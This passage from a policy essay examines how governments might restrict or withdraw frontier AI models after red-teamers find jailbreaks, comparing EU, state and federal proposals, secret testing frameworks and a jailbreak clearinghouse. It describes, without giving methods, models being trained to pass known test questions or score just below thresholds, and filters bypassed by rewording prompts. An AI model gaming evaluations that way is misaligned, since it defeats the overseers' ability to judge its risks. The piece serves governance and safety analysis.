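Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and require a developer to add safeguards or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can demand safeguards only after an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern", but the Act sets no such condition for a withdrawal. Both measures must be "necessary and appropriate", and a court would probably expect stronger evidence for a withdrawal because it is harsher.

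The Commission doesn't approve models in advance. A signatory normally sends in its risk report by the release date, and can sometimes send the full version up to 15 business days later. That may be soon enough for a closed model, but not for an open-weight one.

### California and New York

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have regulated advanced models more strictly. Its successor, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. A California State Assembly committee described it as "very light-touch", with transparency as its main method.

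SB 53 applies most fully to developers with annual revenues above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), these developers must publish a safety framework. When they release a model, they must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators were involved. They don't have to run any particular test or hire an auditor. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, at most 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue.

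New York originally went further. The RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, prohibited large developers from deploying a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Hochul had signed it on condition that legislators amend it, and the amended version she signed on March 27, 2026 removed the ban and a requirement for annual independent audits. It also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

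New York requires a large developer to file a disclosure statement before deploying a model there, but the statement covers things like ownership and contact details, not safety. A red-teamer who found a catastrophic weakness could report it to either state, but neither law would let officials block the model because of it.

The laws make a company's promises enforceable. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty. But the developer can change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company that wants to release a model its framework forbids could therefore rewrite the framework first.

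Both states define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. They exclude information that is publicly accessible "from a source other than a foundation model", meaning a general-purpose AI model. This in effect sets a pre-AI baseline, so a developer can argue that a textbook already contains the dangerous information, but not that a rival's chatbot would have supplied it.

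*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus, in the states and internationally, that developers should be required to adopt and publish safety frameworks. There is much less agreement on who should be able to overrule a developer's decision to release.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on June 2, 2026, ten days before the withdrawal of Fable 5. The order told agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking ability and set a threshold for "covered frontier models". The director of the NSA decides which models cross it. Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those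 partners.

The 30 days therefore come before the release to partners, not the public release. A developer that waits a month between the two could give officials about 60 days with the model before the public release.

The order gives officials no power to act on a bad result, and it states that nothing in its section on testing authorises a mandatory licence or approval for new models. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), another law firm's analysis, still regards the order as important because it creates the institutions for testing models before release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, warns that major developers might decline to take part or that the review might be too short to find the risks. In August a White House official said that the testing framework was complete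 (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026).

### The request to OpenAI

The government asked for a staged release before that framework existed. On June 24, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that officials wanted GPT-5.6 to go first to a short list of trusted partners. During this preview, he said, the government would be "approving access customer by customer". *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came out of talks with two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology. It describes the request as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

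Because this was a request, officials did not have to cite a law, meet a standard of proof or publish evidence, and OpenAI had nothing to appeal. But approving each customer is close to the licensing that the executive order said it did not authorise. OpenAI could in theory have refused, but the government had just forced a competitor's model offline, so refusing could have looked very risky.

The restriction was brief, and GPT-5.6 was available to the public in July. A short preview for defenders may well have been sensible for a model that the UK's AI Security Institute kept jailbreaking. But because the request was informal, outsiders can't tell whether officials had a good reason or would ask the same of every company with a similar model.

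### Why an export-control letter needs so little explanation

The June 12 letter to Anthropic was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's client advisory *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The letter used an older legal method. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department keeps rules on which goods, software and technology need a licence. The rules also let it notify an individual company that a product needs a licence because of an "unacceptable risk" that certain users, such as foreign military intelligence agencies, will obtain it. Lawyers call such a notice an "is informed" letter. In August 2022 the department sent these letters to Nvidia and AMD to restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, then issued general rules that October.

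A letter can take effect immediately, without being published. An agency making an ordinary regulation usually has to publish a proposal, consider comments and explain its decision. A court can strike the regulation down if the explanation is inadequate. Congress exempted most export-control decisions from these requirements and from the usual form of judicial review. A company can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded their legal powers, but those cases are much harder to win. Officials may also have classified evidence that they can't publish.

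Officials have good reasons for this secrecy in ordinary export cases. If they learn that a foreign army is buying a sensor through a shell company, a public explanation could expose their source, and a delay could let the shipment leave. These reasons apply less well to a jailbreak. Publishing the prompt would be dangerous, but officials could safely have described what the bypass exposed and how they had tested it.

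Export controls also fit AI models poorly. They restrict who can receive an item, not how dangerous it may be when Americans use it. They can cover foreign nationals inside the United States because the law treats giving them controlled technology as an export. It is less clear whether answering a user's questions counts as exporting the model, because the user never receives the weights. The rules generally don't cover software that anyone can download for free, so a letter would do little about open weights after publication.

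### The FRONTIER Act

The main bill before Congress, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would replace such letters with a dedicated procedure. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House in July. It was still before House committees in early September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. Trahan argued that "we can't run AI safety on the honor system", in a post quoted by CFO Dive.

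Under the bill, the largest developers would have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would report at least every six months on whether the company's safeguards were adequate, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. This is essentially a comparison of p × H with B. The developer would still make the initial release decision. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects to leaving that calculation to companies with a strong incentive to release. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the bill, prefers licensed verifiers to technical standards fixed in law because verifiers can change their methods as models change.

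A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could restrict the model in stages:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary determination that the model presents such a risk. The company gets a chance to respond and fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. The company has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from the request to decide. The Secretary must share the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it.
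3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To continue the restriction, the Secretary must issue a final order with written findings, which lasts 90 days and is renewable only on new findings.
4. The company can challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington, which can overturn it if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

The bill would require every order to state what would end it and describe any fix that would remove the risk, so Anthropic would have had one set of conditions to meet in June. But a single provisional order could have covered the whole suspension of Fable 5. The bill requires publication only of final orders, and until an order is final, courts may review it only on constitutional grounds. Congress would have received the order and its preliminary basis within three days, but the public might have learned no more than it did. The Secretary, or an officer the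 Secretary chose, would also have conducted the hearing on the Secretary's own order.

Other parts of the federal government, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through this procedure. That would rule out an export-control letter on the same grounds, but it might still allow one based on a different danger, such as the foreign military intelligence use cited in June. The two sides would probably argue over the real reason for such a letter.

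The bill is also unclear about the baseline. One provision, like the state laws, excludes information available from sources other than AI models. Another counts a model's help with a weapon only if that help is "not publicly available". Anthropic's replication of the Amazon results on Kimi K2.7 could be a strong defence if a court decided that help from a competitor's public model was publicly available, but it might be irrelevant if the court considered only sources other than AI models, as in the first provision.

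### Anthropic's draft and other proposals

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, describes its main provisions. They use the same figures for deaths and damage as the FRONTIER Act, but a different procedure:

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's October draft |
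|---|---|---|
| Who can block a model | The Commerce Secretary, by order | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks |
| What officials must show | First a preliminary determination of "imminent catastrophic risk", then written findings | A foreseeable and imminent risk from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control |
| When a judge gets involved | Usually after a final order | Before any block |
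| Outside evaluators | Licensed by the Commerce Department | Registered with the department, but not licensed |

An earlier version of the Obernolte–Trahan proposal also relied on judges. It let a state or federal attorney general ask a court to block a model that a verifier considered too dangerous, according to *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article supporting it.

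Both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Anthropic told lawmakers that its wording on this was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI had made a similar complaint about the draft legislation behind the FRONTIER Act. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it harmful on balance because it would override so many state laws.

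OpenAI proposed a third approach in June. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) explains that under this proposal, the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, would have to evaluate each frontier model before release but could not block its release. The developer could release the model if CAISI missed its deadline, so an understaffed CAISI would have little effect, however dangerous the model was.

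Semafor reported that senators from both parties were also negotiating a bill. Ted Cruz, one of those senators, said it would address catastrophic biological and nuclear threats. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI. His bill would prohibit systems with certain traits, so officials would not have to prove that a particular model was about to cause harm.

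### Should officials have to prove that the danger is imminent?

Anthropic's draft would make it hard for officials to withdraw a useful model on weak evidence, because they would have to present their evidence to someone who worked for neither the government department nor the company. In June, that would probably have forced them to explain how the Amazon bypass exposed Mythos 5's special abilities. A judge could rule quickly, since federal courts can issue temporary restraining orders within hours. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the draft contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). The company has an obvious interest in the standard, as it is the only developer the government has forced to take a frontier model offline.

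Safety advocates saw the draft as a retreat, and Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said it made him "viscerally angry". Shakeel Hashim argued in the publication Transformer that blocking a dangerous model would be much harder under the draft than under the FRONTIER Act, and that evaluators could certify themselves. Bullock expected unlicensed evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

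The critics are right that the standard is too high for a short hold, mainly because of the word "imminent". The harm threshold is less of an obstacle, since a single large cyberattack can do $1 billion in damage. But a red team can show only what a model would let an attacker do, not that an attacker is about to do it. If a judge took "imminent" to mean a probability above 50% of an attack in the near future, officials would usually have to wait for intelligence about a planned attack, or for the attack itself. In the earlier illustration, a 1% probability justified a 30-day hold on a closed model if the time would let officials find and remove the danger.

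A high standard would also weaken voluntary arrangements. OpenAI had more reason to cooperate over GPT-5.6 because officials had just shown that they could go further than making requests. If developers knew the government would probably lose in court, they might refuse its next request.

The FRONTIER Act also uses the word "imminent", but defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of mass harm, so the risk has to exist now or soon, but the harm could come later. That standard is much easier to meet, perhaps too easy for an order that officials can renew indefinitely. A better law might combine the two approaches by letting officials act quickly on modest evidence for the first few weeks and requiring a judge's approval for anything longer.

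The difference matters most for open weights, because officials have to act before publication, when an attack may still be months or years away. If they had to show that an attack was imminent, they could rarely convince a court in time to stop the release. Neither proposal has a separate test for irreversible releases. One option would be to drop the imminence requirement for them and ask whether the model would pose a serious risk that nobody could contain after publication.

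## Avoiding capture and paralysis

Giving someone the power to block a model creates two further risks, capture and paralysis. Capture means that decisions serve a regulated company, a rival or political allies instead of the public. Paralysis means that the regulator never blocks a model because no evidence of danger is ever enough, or blocks every model because none can pass.

Requiring too much proof can paralyze either officials or developers. Officials will seldom be able to act before an attack if they must first prove that it is imminent. The UK's AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, so a developer required to prove that nobody can jailbreak its model will never release one.

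The standard can also cause capture. Nearly every model has a narrow jailbreak, so if any jailbreak were grounds for suspension, officials could suspend almost any company. No government is likely to enforce such a rule against its whole AI industry, so officials would enforce it selectively, and the jailbreak wouldn't explain why they chose a particular company. A very high standard for blocking a release would instead help developers, because they hold most of the evidence that officials would need to meet it. An expensive standard for release would help the largest developers, since OpenAI could easily afford a $1.9 million laboratory trial for each model and a small start-up could not.

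### How developers influence the evidence

Developers pay many of the outside testers. FAR.AI, for example, tests models for OpenAI before release and for governments, including the EU's AI Office, afterwards. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, still criticise OpenAI by name. But even when testers report honestly, a client can distort the evidence by choosing which report to publish.

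Suppose a competent team has a 60% chance of finding a universal jailbreak in an inadequately protected model. If the developer of such a model hires one team, it has a 40% chance of a clean report. If it hires three teams that work independently, it has a 78% chance (1 − 0.6³) of at least one clean report, which it can publish while withholding the others. Readers who initially saw a 20% chance that the model was inadequately protected, and who didn't know about the other teams, would lower their estimate to about 9%, when they should lower it only to about 16%.

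Developers also control what happens to jailbreak reports. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that, among the leading developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete way to report a jailbreak. Both pay rewards for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A researcher must be accepted, sign a non-disclosure agreement, and let the company grade the finding against an unpublished rubric. The company has a reason to grade it low, because a serious jailbreak is embarrassing. Anthropic forbids participants to disclose jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without its consent, and OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, outputs and findings. If a jailbreak works on several companies' models, it is unclear whether the researcher may warn the others.

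Some companies barely respond. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, now SpaceXAI, a universal jailbreak with redacted evidence that the model had given clear guidance on making a chemical weapon. The only reply was automatic. Fear of lawsuits may partly explain such silence, since a record that a company knew about a danger could help a victim prove negligence.

Non-disclosure agreements have a legitimate purpose, because publishing a jailbreak before the developer fixes it would help criminals. That justifies a delay of some months, but not permanent silence about a jailbreak that no longer works. Anthropic has shown that looser terms can work. After the suspension of Fable 5, it opened a channel through which anyone can report a cyber jailbreak without signing an agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish once the timing is settled. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the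 difference between Anthropic's two programmes to outside pressure rather than the severity of the risk. They are probably right in part, though biological jailbreaks are also harder to discuss safely.

### Rivals and officials

A competitor has the skills to find a weakness in a model and may gain customers if officials withdraw it. Amazon, whose finding led to the withdrawal of Fable 5, is both a large investor in Anthropic and a developer of its own models. Regulators should not ignore such reports, because rivals may notice dangers that nobody else does. If a neutral laboratory gets the same result, the rival's motive is no longer a reason to doubt it. But the rival has still chosen whose model to report, and its own model might fail the same test.

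Officials have interests too. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that an administration can extract concessions from a company that can't earn revenue until the government lets it release a model. The concessions might serve the public at first and later become a way to restrict speech. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) accuses the present administration of using its regulatory power to play companies off against one another, and of retaliating against AI companies that set limits on the use of their technology. Allen writes for Protect Democracy, a non-profit that is suing the administration, so this is one side's account. Outsiders can't judge whether officials are doing the same in AI testing without knowing the rules they apply.

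### The secret US testing framework

The White House finished the voluntary framework required by Executive Order 14409 by August 1, 2026, but has no plans to publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft. According to people briefed on the final version, it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national-security risks, but does not clearly define either (Axios, *Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026).

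Governments often consult the companies they regulate, and those companies may spot errors that officials miss, but in this case others had little chance to object. The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* reports that officials mostly left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview. More than 25 organisations, including the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the consumer group Public Citizen, asked the White House to publish the framework. They argued that secrecy could entrench the biggest companies, which know what to prepare for while others have to guess.

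Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the framework on August 7 under the Freedom of Information Act, which entitles people to government records unless an exemption applies. It sued on September 1. The government first responded with 132 pages that were almost entirely blacked out, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request. On October 30 the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House's cybersecurity office, refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* says the refusal came despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September.

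The government had to list the records it was withholding. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), the framework is seven pages long, and another 28 records are messages telling AI companies which "trusted partners" officials had cleared for early access to a model.

Those messages fit CNBC's July report that companies would need explicit government approval for their partner lists. A White House official had replied to that report that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that participation is voluntary, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. The official may still be literally correct, since clearing early users isn't the same as approving a public release.

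Officials justified the refusal by citing national security, confidential business information and privileged advice. The partner names come from companies' customer lists, which is a good reason to withhold them. The case for withholding the entire framework is weaker, because officials had already shown it to selected companies. In early November, Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the question.

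Even winning in court would come too late to affect most releases. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* notes that the Department of Education took 171 days on average to answer a simple request, nearly six times as long as the framework's 30-day review.

### Testing by a second government

The UK's AI Security Institute can check the claims of both American developers and American officials, but it has no legal right to see a model. It relies on developers' goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. This gives it a reason to avoid embarrassing the companies, though the many jailbreaks it has published suggest it hasn't been very timid.

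In September 2026 the National Cyber Director's office asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. A senior official explained the request to Politico: "Because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The official also said that the government wanted to secure American systems before partners got the models. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute, announcing that only a set of US organisations could use the model and that the company was working with the government to expand access.

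There is a security argument for testing a model first, since one that finds software flaws lets its first users start repairs sooner. But the order also affects the evidence. If the institute gets a model only days before release, it may not have time to find what the Americans missed, and the government deciding on access will have only its own results.

The administration has since reversed the request, according to a Telegraph report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). That restored the second opinion, but officials could make the same request again. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed sharing with foreign governments among the matters the unpublished framework left unclear.

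### Publishing the rules but not the tests

The simplest remedy is for regulators to publish their criteria. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret* compares this with banking, where outside auditors need to know what counts as a violation. If officials had to say in advance which result leads to which restriction, they would find it much harder to favour a friend or punish an opponent.

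Some secrecy is still necessary. A hostile government could learn from a full description of the tests which attacks nobody checks for. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass them without making it safer. In biology, a list of correct answers might itself be dangerous. These reasons apply to some parts of a framework and not others:

| Part of the framework | Publish it? | Reason |
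|---|---|---|
| Which models it covers, who decides and by when | Yes | Of little use to an attacker |
| Which results lead to which restrictions | Yes | Lets outsiders compare decisions |
| Requirements for trusted partners | Yes | Lets any organisation see whether it qualifies |
| Names of trusted partners | Only with their consent | Could show thieves whom to target |
| Test questions and answers | Only old ones that are safe to share | Developers could train on them, and some are dangerous |
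| Working jailbreaks | No | Attackers could copy them |

A developer could still train its model to score just below a published threshold. Regulators can reduce this problem by changing the secret questions often and testing whether a little further training restores the missing ability. Published criteria also go out of date, so officials should be able to depart from them for a new kind of danger, provided they explain why in writing.

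### Who measures and who decides

Under the executive order, the director of the NSA both sets the standard for a "covered" model and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that this leaves no qualified outsider to catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors, while government agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' money. The extra step would take up scarce time in a 30-day review.

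The proposal protects against capture by companies better than against capture by officials. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose the assessors. Publishing a short, unclassified statement of each result would help, because an official who wanted to exaggerate a finding would have to contradict the statement. It should also describe what the test left out. Separating measurement from decisions makes it easier for a decision-maker to misunderstand a result, for instance by taking success on easy tasks as proof of a rare ability.

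Private assessors need different protection. If developers choose and pay them, the most lenient firms may get the most work. A regulator could instead charge all developers a fee and assign assessors at random from a list of qualified firms. It would need a separate list for each field, because random assignment from a single list would sometimes send a biology problem to a team that mainly knows software. The regulator could also require developers to register every outside test before it starts, which would reveal when a company hires three teams but publishes only one report. The larger obstacle is that few people can do this work, and many of them have worked, or hope to work, for the companies they would assess.

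### Comparison tests, time limits and equal treatment

After a credible demonstration, a neutral laboratory should repeat it within a fixed number of days on the other models that attackers could use. Anthropic made this comparison itself in June, and no neutral body has published one. Ten days may be enough for a software task, but not for biological laboratory work, where a rushed test could easily miss a danger. For biology, experts should instead give a preliminary judgement by the deadline.

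The comparison won't stay valid for long. The AI Security Institute found that recent open-weight models matched the hacking abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months during most of 2025. An official who blocks a closed model because nothing similar is freely available should therefore repeat the comparison within about four months. As described earlier, every developer could also excuse its weak safeguards by pointing to everyone else's. A comparison should therefore affect how urgently officials restrict one model, but it shouldn't determine how safe the whole industry needs to be.

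A temporary order that lapses unless further evidence supports it prevents a suspension from outlasting the reason for it. The time limit should pause while the developer withholds something the laboratory needs, to keep the developer from stalling until the order lapses. Preventing indefinite orders means accepting that the regulator will sometimes run out of time when the danger is real.

Equal treatment means applying the same threshold to every developer, including the one that made the accusation. The US framework can't achieve this, because participation is voluntary and open models are outside it. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", two Chinese open-weight models (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). American officials can't compel a Chinese company to submit a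 model, but they can download the published weights and run the same tests. They would then learn whether withdrawing an American model was likely to achieve anything, even though they couldn't withdraw the Chinese one.

Requiring every developer to undergo the full assessment would be expensive and could burden small developers whose models are weak. A quick screening test would let most of them avoid it. Closed and open-weight models need different tests, so equal treatment shouldn't mean identical procedures.

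### Appeals

A right of appeal gives officials a reason to keep good records and lets someone else correct their mistakes. If only developers can appeal, errors will tend to be corrected in their favour, so a researcher whose report the regulator dismisses should also be able to ask for a second look. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest something similar for reports that companies grade themselves. Under their proposal, an independent expert would hear the appeal, the company's leaders would have to approve any decision to overrule the expert, and the company would publish how often that happened.

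A wealthy company could use appeals to exhaust a regulator. To limit this, the rules could keep a temporary order in force during the appeal and require a decision within days. The judge would probably need a technical adviser, and some evidence would have to stay confidential.

Companies also need a formal decision before they can appeal. Just Security argues that courts would quickly stop the administration from imposing mandatory licences without Congress's authority. That is little help to a company facing an informal request. According to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI agreed to the limited release of GPT-5.6 in June even though it opposed lasting government control of access. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* recommends legislation because any president can undo safeguards that exist only in executive orders.

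### A clearinghouse for jailbreak reports

Researchers who find a security flaw can report it to CERT/CC, a coordination centre that has operated since 1988. It tells the affected companies, gives them time to fix the flaw, and then publishes an advisory, so no company can keep the finding secret forever. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an equivalent for AI jailbreaks. It would accept reports all year, grade them on a common scale with help from specialists, and notify governments and all affected developers at the same time. After giving developers a reasonable time to respond, it would release statistics on how quickly each company fixed its models and help researchers publish safely. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to CERT/CC.

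The clearinghouse would address several routes to capture, because developers would no longer decide who hears about a jailbreak or how serious it is. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that developers fund the rewards, but this could give the largest companies influence over the clearinghouse. A fixed levy would be safer than voluntary contributions.

A collection of working jailbreaks would also be very attractive to thieves, and an intelligence agency that received early notice might prefer to use a jailbreak rather than see it fixed. Open-weight models pose a further problem because nobody can repair the copies that people have already downloaded. If a jailbreak also works on those copies, the clearinghouse may have to withhold the method indefinitely and publish only that it exists and how severe it is.

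### An illustrative case

The following case and its numbers are invented. Company A sells a closed model to the public. Its competitor, Company B, reports a prompt that gets A's model to write working attacks on office software. Under the regulator's published rule, a bypass exposes a dangerous ability if it lets the model solve at least 10 more of 40 secret hacking tasks than the best alternative available to attackers.

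| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The clearinghouse receives the report, notes that B competes with A, and sends it to A and the regulator |
| 2 | A neutral laboratory finds that the prompt works in 14 of 20 tries on the released model, while the plain request never works |
| 3 | The regulator asks A in writing whether the bypass exposes abilities that attackers can't get elsewhere, and orders it to block similar requests from unverified users for up to 30 days |
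| 10 | The laboratory gives the 40 tasks to A's model, B's model and the best open-weight model, using the best bypass it has for each; they solve 22, 7 and 9 |
| 14 | A installs a new filter, and testers get past it within a day by rewording the prompt |
| 21 | A installs a better filter, and a skilled team spends five days failing to get past it |
| 27 | The regulator, which took no part in the testing, lifts the order and publishes its reasons |

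On day 3 nobody knows how serious the bypass is, so the regulator restricts one kind of request instead of the whole model. In the earlier example, a full 30-day hold cost users $100 million, so it was justified only if the probability of serious harm was at least 2%, assuming half the risk fell in the first month. If the narrower order costs $5 million and prevents the same harm, a probability of 0.1% is enough to justify it. Company A can appeal immediately, but the order stays in force during the appeal.

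The comparison on day 10 shows a gap of 13 tasks between A's model and the best alternative, so the restriction continues. If the two models were equally able and each typically solved about 9 tasks, a gap of at least 10 would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. If A's model had solved only 12 tasks, the regulator would have lifted the order that day and left A to fix the jailbreak as an ordinary fault. The threshold of 10 is a judgement, but the regulator set it before knowing whose model it would affect.

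The five-day search is a test that a good developer can pass, though it doesn't prove that the second filter is unbeatable. Company A also searches its records for earlier use of the bypass and finds none. Its new filter blocks 2% of harmless programming requests, and the regulator includes that figure in its published reasons. The model stays on sale with the stricter filter.

If the second filter had failed too, the regulator would have had until day 33 to ask a judge for a longer restriction. It could have presented the 13-task gap and the two failed repairs as evidence, and it would have had to repeat the comparison within four months. If A had instead been about to publish the model's weights, the regulator would have ordered a delay that did not end automatically, and a new filter would not have been enough to lift it.
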